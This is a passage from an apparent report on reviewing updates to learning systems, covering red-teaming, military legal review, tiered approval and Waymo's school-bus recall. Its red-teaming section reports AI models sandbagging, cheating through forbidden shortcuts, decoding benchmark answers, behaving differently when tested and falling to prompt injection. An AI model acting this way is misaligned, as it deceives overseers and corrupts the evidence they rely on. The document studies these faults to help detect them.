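Different tools also found different faults. Petri, an automated auditing program, holds long conversations from a set of starting scenarios. When the investigator was given summaries of Petri's standard conversations, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. But it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with ordinary conversation alone. The count for a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. A company that relies on one tool could miss the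 same kind of fault in every update.

How easily red teaming finds a fault also depends on how the fault got into the model. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training in concealment. A learning loop usually trains on examples of behaviour, so it is more like the second case, although ordinary updates don't include training in concealment.

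Human auditors have also struggled. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is during a test. They adapted the blind auditing game of Marks and colleagues (2025) and made it harder by letting the red team build sound models that looked suspicious. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly, having missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right.

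Training was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

One team and a handful of models are too few to establish a reliable success rate, and in both studies someone had hidden the faults on purpose. An accidental fault, such as a coding agent no longer asking about deletions, is probably easier to catch, especially when the auditors have a list of changes and can compare the update with the version currently deployed. Neither study measured how much these advantages help.

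### Why a new model needs new tests

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat by using a forbidden or deceptive shortcut. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, and the rates varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Models from the same developer can also differ widely. Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, while Faisal gives 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for its successor, Opus 5.5. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little. These margins can't explain a gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8%.

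A model that does well on one test may do badly on another. Gray Swan also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's newest models were among the best on this test, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's had the lowest rates of cheating.

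A company that replaces the model inside its coding agent can't rely on the old model's red-teaming results, even if the prompts and tools stay the same. It should keep the old attacks, since these often still work, and measure their success rates again.

### When the red team finds nothing

A clean result may only mean that the testers weren't good enough or gave up too soon. In Gray Swan's public exercise of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, but only 1,179 of them had any success. If a company had picked three participants at random, there would have been a 40% chance that none had succeeded. Many of the others may have made only a few attempts, so a company that hires testers needs to know how hard they tried.

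*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that a single query made models break the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, and that with ten queries the figure approached 100% for most models. A red team that tries each attack only once would make these agents look much safer than they are.

When a red team finds no faults in an update, the company can learn more from that result if it has also planted faults of its own. Suppose it gives the team the real candidate mixed in with ten altered copies of the coding agent, each with a planted fault. If the team finds eight of the planted faults and nothing in the candidate, that is fairly good evidence that the candidate has no similar fault. If it finds only two, finding nothing in the candidate is very weak evidence. Planted faults take time to make. They may also be easier to find than real ones, so even a high detection rate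 is weak evidence about dangers that nobody has imagined.

Some models can also recognise a test. Taylor and colleagues note that leading models may behave differently during evaluations. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. An agent that asks permission to delete files only when the task looks like a test would pass a careless red-team exercise.

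The red team can reduce this problem by building its attacks from real sessions, with the users' details removed, and running them in a copy of the normal working environment. It can also compare the results with those of more artificial tests. Suppose the agent deletes files without asking in 1% of the artificial tasks and 6% of the realistic ones. The agent may have recognised the artificial tasks as tests, or those tasks may have been easier. Reviewers should use the 6% figure in either case. No simulation is perfectly realistic, so the company should also check whether the agent behaves the same way after release.

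### Who chooses the targets

Developers who pay a red team can influence what it finds without asking anyone to hide anything, by limiting its time or access or by pointing it at the parts of the system they trust most. The Petri results show how much the choice of starting scenarios affects what an audit finds, even when nobody is trying to steer it.

Outside evaluators can help, but only if they have a lot of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Even so, a team working inside a company needs that company's continued cooperation. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent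 Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight, and Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports wider doubts about evaluators' independence and the state of their science. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Most companies can't bring in outsiders to red team every update, but they can keep the developers from controlling the exercise. For the coding agent, whoever is responsible for the limits on its behaviour should choose the red team's main targets, and the team should be free to add others. The red team should report its findings directly to the people who decide whether to release the update, and its pay and future work shouldn't depend on whether the update passes.

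### Human exercises and five-hourly releases

Careful red teaming by people is far too slow for some learning loops. The first 160 person-hours in Taylor and colleagues' game would take four people a working week. A company that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor can, would release about 20 more between Monday morning and Friday afternoon.

Such a company can run automated attacks on every candidate and have people attack a fixed version regularly, perhaps once a month. The automated tests would replay the saved attacks on both the candidate and the deployed version, generate new variations, and block the release if the candidate did clearly worse. Unusual updates, such as a new tool or a different underlying model, should wait for the human team, as should any candidate whose behaviour has moved too far from the last version that people attacked.

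The automated part needs a reliable way to recognise a failure, and AI judges are still weak at this. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a test in which models had to find the cheating in 169 records of AI agents doing research. The records averaged 264 commands, and typically only one of these was a cheat. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. If *P* is the share of a judge's accusations that are correct and *R* is the share of cheating commands that it finds,

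*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A judge with *P* and *R* both at 65% would score 65. It would miss about a third of the cheating commands, and about a third of its accusations would be false. The AI Security Institute improved its own monitor several times and still treats the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds. Asking the agents doesn't solve the problem either, because according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models the institute tested took banned shortcuts, and when asked afterwards they said this was wrong less than half the time.

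Automated checks work better when testers design tasks so that failures leave evidence a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without a person or an AI model judging its behaviour. The coding agent's testers could put a marked file in a folder that the agent has no permission to clear, and check after each run whether the file is still there. This catches only the failures they prepared for, so they still need people to look for others. When the human team finds a new attack, it should add the attack to the automated set the same day, so that testers can run it against the next candidate within hours.

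## Legal and ethical review of updates

An update can pass testing and red-teaming and still be wrong to release, because testers check it against aims and limits chosen earlier. Reviewers have to judge whether those choices are still right.

The candidate crack detector found 20 more of the 2,000 cracked insulators than the electricity company's current version. Suppose 1,800 of those insulators are glass and 200 are ceramic. The current version finds 95% of each, while the candidate finds 1,750 of the glass ones (97%) but only 170 of the ceramic ones (85%). If the ceramic insulators are mostly on old lines through villages, people there would live with three times as many missed cracks, while everyone else would get safer lines. Testers can count the results for each material separately if someone asks them to, but testing can't settle whether the company may move risk from one group of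 people to another.

Retraining can also make a system useful for something nobody approved. Suppose the company retrains the drone to recognise people better so that it can keep away from them. The drone now recognises people so well that the police ask to borrow it to search for a suspect. It still passes all its tests, but the safety board approved it only for avoiding people.

| Question for the reviewer | Evidence the reviewer needs |
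|---|---|
| Is the objective still acceptable? | The original statement of intent, complaints, and changes in the law or in circumstances |
| Who bears the errors? | Errors broken down by place and group, with the harm that each kind does |
| Is anyone using the system for something never approved? | Logs of actual use, set beside the list of approved uses |
| Can people still understand and stop it? | Trials with ordinary operators, and records of overrides |

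Reviewers can approve an update, approve it with conditions, send it back or reject it. They also need the power to withdraw approval from the version in service, because a problem they find in a candidate may also exist in that version. For the crack detector, a sensible decision would be to release the candidate on lines with glass insulators and keep the current version on the old lines until the developers have fixed how the candidate handles ceramic insulators.

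### Weapons that change after their legal review

One of the oldest formal duties of legal review applies to weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper for the Asser Institute, Kwik (2025) notes that states generally do little to implement this duty and that reviewers often treat it as a single check just before adoption. Some states, including the UK and Belgium, review a weapon at several stages. But Article 36 covers only the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, and a learning system continues to develop after adoption.

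Some states require another review when a weapon changes. Australia's rule covers "adaptations and modifications", and the UK's covers any change in a system's use or capability. These rules are easy to apply to a new warhead but harder to apply to retraining, which alters a neural network's weights slightly every time. An army that retrained weekly would need a legal review every week if every altered weight counted as a change, but if none did, the weapon could eventually behave quite differently from the one the lawyers approved.

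A change in a system's behaviour, or in where and how people use it, is a better reason to reopen a review than a change in its weights. Kwik thinks people often overstate how readily learning during operation invalidates a review, since changing individual weights doesn't fundamentally alter what an algorithm does. That is probably true of most small updates, but a routine update can sometimes change behaviour a great deal. A single pass through ordinary training data, for example, made chatbots much more willing to answer harmful requests.

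### When the Pentagon requires another review

The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but has its own rules. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023) covers the design, testing and use of autonomous weapons, some of which need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's toolkit for responsible AI, quotes the directive's rule for variants of an approved weapon. A variant needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that it falls outside the earlier approval.

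If officials have approved a drone that attacks armoured vehicles in open country, adding lorries to its target list would probably require a new review, as would sending it into a city, even if its software had not changed. Retraining it on more photographs of the same tanks probably would not. Retraining it to recognise new camouflage is a harder case, because camouflage is an enemy countermeasure and the rule does not quantify "substantially". An army could reasonably treat that retraining as routine or as grounds for a full review, depending on how far the new camouflage departs from what the reviewers expected.

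The requirement to retest is broader. Kwik quotes a 2020 summary by a congressional analyst, which says that any change to a system's operating state would require it to go through testing and evaluation again. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that the directive requires periodic reviews of training and doctrine, and an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators". An update can undermine both the training and the interface without making the system less accurate. Suppose targets labelled "80% certain" were real eight times in ten with the old version, but are real six times in ten with the new one. Operators who learned to trust that label now need new training, or the developers need to correct the scores.

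Breaking Defense reported that experts saw the 2023 directive as a clearer procedure, supported by a flowchart and a working group, rather than a major new restriction. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it might even give commanders and project managers permission to proceed.

The directive must now be reviewed much more often. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a yearly review after that. Annett and Giordano had asked for a revision every two or three years. The 90-day deadline fell in early September 2026, so anyone planning a system update needs to check the directive's current text against the 2023 rules described here.

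Revising the rules every year could help them keep up with the technology, but it also gives officials more opportunities to weaken them. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports Senator Ruben Gallego's warning that an update that cut safeguards and disrupted rigorous reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that foreign adversaries would manipulate weapons to cause such incidents.

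CSIS argues that the rules should cover more software by counting the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This seems right for updates, because retraining a program that ranks targets can change whom an army attacks, even if the missile stays the same and a person still orders each strike.

### Matching the approver to the risk

The UK's approach focuses on who must approve a system. Under JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence requires an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project, and another whenever material changes to its scope or outputs suggest the overall risk has changed. Assessors combine the likelihood and impact of harm into a rating, which determines how senior the approver must be. The riskiest cases can go to ministers. AI that contributes to the use of physical force gets special attention, as do novel and contentious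 applications.

After an update, testers must check old behaviours as well as new ones, partly to catch catastrophic forgetting. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, including ethical ones, the MoD requires its staff to take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

The rating is based on residual risk, which is the risk that remains when precautions are in place and "working as intended". This is a weakness for learning systems because an update may stop the precautions working. Suppose assessors give a targeting aid a moderate rating because an officer checks every recommendation. An update then doubles the number of recommendations, and the officer starts approving them after a glance. The precaution still exists on paper, so the update may go to an approver who is too junior. Reviewers should therefore test the precautions with the candidate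 update before using the rating to decide who approves it.

### New knowledge about an unchanged system

Most rules for repeating a review apply when the weapon or its use changes. Kwik argues that they miss cases in which only people's knowledge has changed, and gives two hypothetical examples.

In one case, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from a particular angle, confuses the recognition software. The fault was there from the start, but careful testing with local clothing hadn't revealed it. In the other case, officers under pressure write urgent-sounding requests to a chatbot that helps them analyse targets. The chatbot treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed ahead of accuracy and identifies civilians as targets. A month passes before a non-governmental organisation's report exposes the errors.

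A rule that applied only to modified weapons wouldn't reopen either approval. Belgium's rule might, because it requires another evaluation when relevant new information appears.

Kwik's proposal, Iterative Assessment, would make this normal practice. Legal approval would remain provisional after adoption. Reviewers would collect data from operations without waiting for complaints, and could change their decision at once. They might forbid use of the drones in regions where people wear the clothing. They might withdraw approval for the chatbot altogether, because a model that responds to urgency might also respond to anger or desperation in ways nobody has tested.

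A formal review would probably take longer than the month in which these deaths occurred, so commanders would have to act first. Kwik describes several reasonable responses to the drone reports, such as no longer using the drones, sending them only where surveillance has found no local civilians, or using them only for defence in places without civilians. It would be unreasonable to keep flying them wherever nobody was wearing distinctive clothing, because the commanders know that the drones misidentify local people but don't yet know that the clothing is the cause. Until they do, they should act on the broadest plausible explanation.

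This depends on reports reaching people who can see the pattern. A platoon that sees one mistaken strike may dismiss it as a freak accident, while an officer with reports from five platoons probably wouldn't. Kwik acknowledges that armies often collect too little information after attacks and tend to record whether they hit the target, not whether they harmed civilians. The proposal would also take staff and equipment from other work. It recommends good practice rather than describing what the law already requires, and the invented cases can't show how many deaths it would prevent. Still, its central idea would be useful well outside war. A hospital that discovers an old fault in its sepsis model should reopen the approval even if nobody has updated the model.

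### Missing triggers in American procurement

Reviewers can act on an update only if something prompts a team to bring it to them. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Pentagon's purchasing rules for software provide such prompts. They followed two programs through the planning stage, an imaginary one that recommends targets to a human operator and ordinary flight-planning software. They judged whether the guidance on each of five concerns was explicit, partial or absent.

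For the targeting program, the rules gave explicit guidance only on testing. They partly covered data, cybersecurity and traceability, management after release, and human oversight. The same rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps come from features specific to AI.

For a learning loop, the most important gap is in management after release. Government-wide guidance supports contracts that require continued monitoring, rollback, and performance standards for new versions. But Lugo and Davis found no standard way to detect drift, and no clear thresholds for retraining or reauthorising a model. They warn of "procedural flattening", in which a team handles a major change to a model as an ordinary software update. They also found no clear requirement to record which data, weights and settings produced each release. Without such records, investigators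 might be unable to tell whether a bad recommendation came from poisoned data, a compromised model or a flaw in the code.

Lugo and Davis recommend that each program's support plan state what would trigger monitoring, retraining, rollback and fresh authorisation. For a targeting program, the plan might require a new authorisation whenever detection falls three points below the reference version or the army moves the system to a new region. The right numbers would differ between programs.

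The findings are one expert's judgements about documents, because only one of the two researchers had the experience to do the coding. They don't show how real programs behave, and a good team could fill the gaps itself. The study's principal documents also don't include Directive 3000.09, whose rule on variants provides a trigger for review. That rule may not help here, though, because the hypothetical program only advises a person and might not need senior review.

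### Boards that advise and boards that can block

Ethical review is worthwhile only if it sometimes changes what an organisation does. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, has a mixed record on this. In 2019 its AI ethics board, a group of outside experts, advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology wasn't reliable enough. Axon took the advice and agreed not to sell it at that time.

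In 2022 a majority of Axon's AI ethics board voted against even a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. The vote didn't stop the company's chief executive from announcing a plan a few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, to develop such drones for schools. Nine members, a majority of the board, resigned, and Axon paused the project at about the same time. The resignations, a step each member could take only once, may have helped to stop the project, but there was also strong public criticism.

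An advisory board depends on managers who are willing to listen, or on publicity. Neither is reliable for routine updates, because the public rarely hears about a retrained model. A board that can block a release, such as Waymo's Safety Board, doesn't need to persuade anyone.

Companies usually give the power to block an update to their own senior staff, who may share the company's interest in releasing on time. Outsiders are more independent but often know less about the system, and few companies would give them a permanent veto. One compromise would be to let outside reviewers delay a serious update for, say, 30 days and require a written reply from the chief executive. The company could still go ahead, but it couldn't announce the release before the reviewers had finished.

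Public cases like Axon's can't show how often review works, because disputes attract more attention than quiet corrections. Developers may also drop a bad idea when they know a board will see it. An organisation can learn more from its own records of what each board asked for, what changed as a result and what happened after release. If a board has approved 200 updates without imposing any conditions, the organisation should find out why. It could send the board a realistic file for an update with a known ethical problem and see whether the board objects, much as a company can plant faults to test its red team.

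### Sorting updates by consequence

Slow reviews can do harm too. In November 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance on weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as an attempt to reform historically lengthy approvals. An army that waits months for permission to respond to new camouflage may lose soldiers in the meantime. But if reviewers hurry through every update equally, they will spend too little time on the few that could do the most damage.

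The remedy is to sort updates into tiers by what could happen if they go wrong. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, offer a way to identify systems that need the most care. They propose stricter oversight when a military system depends on machine learning that brings risks such as drift, and also helps to decide on the use of lethal force, with some autonomy and with or without human oversight. These criteria sort systems, so an army would still have to sort the updates to each one. For a drone that recognises vehicles and asks an officer before attacking, the tiers might be:

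| Tier | Example | What it requires | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | More photographs of vehicles already on the target list | Standard tests against the incumbent and the reference version | Release manager | Same day |
| Significant | New camouflage or decoys in the same region | Routine tests, a short red-team exercise, a count of errors that endanger civilians, and a legal adviser's check that the earlier approval still applies | Legal adviser and operations commander, who must both agree | 48 hours |
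| Major | A new type of target, or use in a city | Full legal and ethical review, field trials and new operator training | Senior review board | Weeks or months |
| Emergency restriction | Reports that the drone has mistaken civilians for targets | Stop or limit its use first, then investigate | Any commander using it | At once |

Routine updates are those within the change envelope. Significant updates can meet the 24-to-48-hour target that West and colleagues want for useful battlefield changes, but only if the legal adviser is on call and the tests are ready beforehand. If the adviser can't tell within 48 hours whether the earlier approval applies, the update should move up to the major tier.

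Sorting updates by significance saves a lot of review work. Suppose the army makes 100 updates a year, of which 80 are routine, 16 significant and 4 major. If a full review takes 200 hours, fully reviewing every update would take 20,000 hours. If only major updates get a full review, significant ones take 20 hours each and routine ones need no human review, the total falls to 16 × 20 + 4 × 200, or 1,120 hours.

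The saving also gives developers a reason to label an update as routine, so someone else should assign the tier, based on the worst plausible consequence. Reviewers should also check some routine updates afterwards, starting with those that changed the system's behaviour most and then adding a few at random. A small random sample alone isn't enough, because if five of the 80 routine updates belong in a higher tier, checking eight at random has only about a 42% chance of finding any of them.

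Small updates can add up to a major one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a weapon for one setting can make it perform worse in others. For example, a drone that receives 30 routine updates in a European winter may still do well on European tests but recognise vehicles less reliably in a desert. The army should therefore give the drone a major review whenever its behaviour differs from the reference version by a set amount, and at least once a year.

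Emergency restrictions need different treatment from other changes. A commander should be able to ground a drone without asking a board, because people could die during the delay. However, grounding it may also leave troops with less protection. Lifting the restriction should require a major review, or at least a finding that the report that prompted it was wrong.

Some updates will skip review, especially in war, and someone outside the team should know about them. The U.S. congressional provision *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the secretary of defense to give notice of waivers under the directive. A company could similarly report every skipped review to its directors within a week. If the same kind of update skips review every month, the directors should either move those updates to a lower tier or hire more reviewers.

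## Checking effects on other systems, people and operating domains

People who sort updates into tiers need to know how far each update's effects extend, but developers naturally look hardest at the part they changed. Cross-domain analysis is the study of an update's effects beyond that part, on other systems, people, the environments where the system works and fields the developers know little about.

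Armed forces call land, sea, air, space and cyberspace operating domains. Suppose a navy retrains an uncrewed patrol boat to save power by switching off its radar and using pictures from a drone overhead. The boat does well in sea trials, but it now depends on an aircraft, a radio link and navigation satellites, so an enemy could blind it by jamming the link. The trials wouldn't reveal this weakness unless someone who understood jamming had asked for a test of it.

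A domain can also be a field of expertise, and an expert in one field may notice effects that experts in others would probably miss. Suppose a hospital retrains its sepsis model, and the new version raises 30 alerts a day instead of 20. The data scientists are pleased because it catches more cases. The head nurse points out that each alert takes a nurse 20 minutes, so the extra ten take more than three hours a day. The pharmacist expects more patients to receive antibiotics they don't need.

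### Waymo and the stopped school buses

An update can also cause harm through an older feature that nobody changed. This happened to Waymo in 2025, and the company explained how in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software classified a car as being in a bus's way, the car would move.

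The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's signals were still active. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
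| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm retracts. Waymo later identifies this as the first known case |
| 25 September | A car's behaviour leads to the first of 12 related citations |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events, find the cause and write a fix |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release the fix outside the normal schedule |
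| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

The fix reached every car 56 days after the first known case. Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault. It had already replaced the software by the time it filed the recall, so no car had to be taken to a workshop.

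The fix makes the car prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over letting other vehicles proceed. That is clearly the right order, but the update could have side effects. A car that is less likely to move could block an ambulance coming up behind it, so testers would need to check that case too.

### Passes that the recall may not explain

The recall covers one defect, but Waymo's cars have also passed school buses in ways that don't obviously fit it. On 22 September, the date of the first known case, a Waymo in Atlanta passed a bus that was unloading children, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. The car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near the children and turned left around it. That doesn't sound like the incident in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on, so these may be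 two events with different causes. Media reports of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, which it recorded in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas reported five more illegal passes of school buses in November, after Waymo had said that software updates had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, since Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. It believed that the updated cars already did better than human drivers around school buses.

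The passes continued after every car had the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, describes the best-documented one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In Austin on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises cars from a distance. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", although the bus was flashing its lights and had two stop arms out. The car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

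The board has not yet determined the probable cause, but this sequence differs from the one in the recall. The car had stopped and sent a request for help, and a person gave the wrong answer. A better prediction method would not have corrected that answer. If a company used its assistants' answers as training labels, such a mistake could also train later versions to misread active signals.

Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin district had documented 23 illegal passes by late January. The safety board later added a 25 March pass to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026).

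On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A query is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), quoting the regulator's filing, reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

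"A majority" is hard to interpret because the total in the filing is confidential. The first known case came only eight weeks before the fix was completed, and the query came almost 51 weeks after it. If the regulator had counted 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it, the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to about 0.6. The fix could therefore have removed one cause and left others, or only partly removed the original cause.

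The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that the recall's explanation doesn't match many of the videos, because the cars often didn't visibly stop or even slow down. This is a good reason to look for other causes. Koopman's comparison with human drivers is weaker. It compares 24 violations by about 200 robotaxis, or 12%, with roughly 1% of Austin's human drivers, but a robotaxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car and so encounters more buses. A fair comparison would use the number of stopped buses each group encountered.

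Koopman also proposes that, until Waymo solves the problem, it should treat stopped school buses as outside the cars' operational design domain, the conditions they are designed to drive in. The cars could avoid bus stops at the times school districts publish. Waymo would lose some rides, but this is a sensible precaution while several explanations remain possible, because it doesn't depend on knowing why the cars fail.

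### Finding an interaction before release

A cross-domain analysis starts with a map of everything that uses the changed part's output, directly or indirectly. For Waymo's August release, the map would include every feature that acts on predictions of other road users' behaviour, including the feature for priority vehicles. Engineers can find many of these links by reading the code. If one large neural network performs most of the functions, the code may not show clear boundaries between them, so engineers have to experiment, for example by distorting the predictions slightly and recording which of the car's decisions change. The map should also include people, such as remote assistants and school bus drivers.

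Next, the analysts list the ways in which these parts could cause harm together. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas explain in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), is one technique for doing this. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured child, and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each action and what feedback the controller receives. They then take each command and consider four ways it could be unsafe. For the command to drive on near a school bus, this might give:

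| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The car doesn't give it when it should | The car stays still and blocks an ambulance | A fix makes the car wait for the bus whatever is behind it |
| The car gives it when it shouldn't | The car passes while the stop arm is out | The car wrongly predicts that the bus wants to leave |
| The timing or order is wrong | The car moves as the arm starts to retract, with a child still crossing | The car anticipates the end of the signals |
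| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car stops halfway past the bus, in the children's path | The car notices the arm too late |

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could arise, including cases where every part works as intended. This suits learning systems because a search for broken parts would miss a conflict between two working ones. However, the method is slow because a robotaxi can issue many commands in many situations. The table is also much easier to fill in when the analysts already know what went wrong.

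The third step is to simulate the parts together. The analysts can measure an interaction by testing the old and new predictors with the older feature switched on and off. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the number of illegal passes per 1,000 simulated bus encounters, where *i* is 1 for the new predictor and *j* is 1 if the feature is on. The interaction is

*I* = (*p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀) − (*p*₀₁ − *p*₀₀)

Suppose there are 8 passes per 1,000 encounters with the new predictor and the feature on, and none in the other three arrangements. Then *I* = 8, and the whole problem comes from the combination. Testing the new predictor with the feature off would find nothing, and neither would testing the feature with the old predictor. Even a test of the complete system would need enough bus scenes, because one with only 50 encounters would miss the fault about two times in three. Waymo didn't explain in its recall report why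 its tests had missed the real fault.

The simulation should include people's mistakes as well. Suppose cars ask remote assistants about school buses 1,000 times a month and get a wrong answer once in 200 times, or five times a month. If an update makes the cars more cautious and they ask twice as often, they will get ten wrong answers a month, even though neither the cars nor the assistants have become less accurate. The assistants would also be busier, which could raise their error rate.

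The owner of each affected part should then answer in writing before the release. NHTSA's questions to Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) would be a good starting point. NHTSA asked when a car may pass a stopped school bus, how the car or a remote assistant decides this, and how Waymo changes the assistants' interface. It also asked for a dated description of every related design change since March 2020, with the reason for it and the versions before and after, as well as any changes planned for the next 120 days. It also asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, the number missing from the comparison with human drivers.

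The regulator had to ask these questions after the incidents. Before the August release, the person responsible for the priority-vehicle feature could have answered the simpler question of whether the new predictions would make the car move where it used to wait. The head of remote assistance could have estimated how many more questions the cars would send, and a lawyer could have listed the situations in which making way for another vehicle is illegal. An owner's silence shouldn't count as agreement, because the busiest owners may be responsible for the most important parts of the system.

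Some of those affected work outside the company, such as school district staff, who know which buses the district uses, how their signals look and where they stop. Austin's district eventually lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Two or three more violations followed. Four hours is enough to record how the lights look, but probably not to reproduce the mix of traffic, predictions and remote advice that leads a car to pass a bus illegally. A company can't consult every district about every update, but it could agree with them in advance on the kinds of change they want to hear about.

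### Systems that go wrong only together

Some harmful interactions involve learning systems that belong to different companies. In 2017 automatic pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied its effect on margins, the difference between the price of fuel and its wholesale cost. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred this from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals.

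Adoption raised average margins by about 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did, which is a little over 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a litre. The rise began about a year after both stations had adopted, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. The version published in 2024 also found that in areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted.

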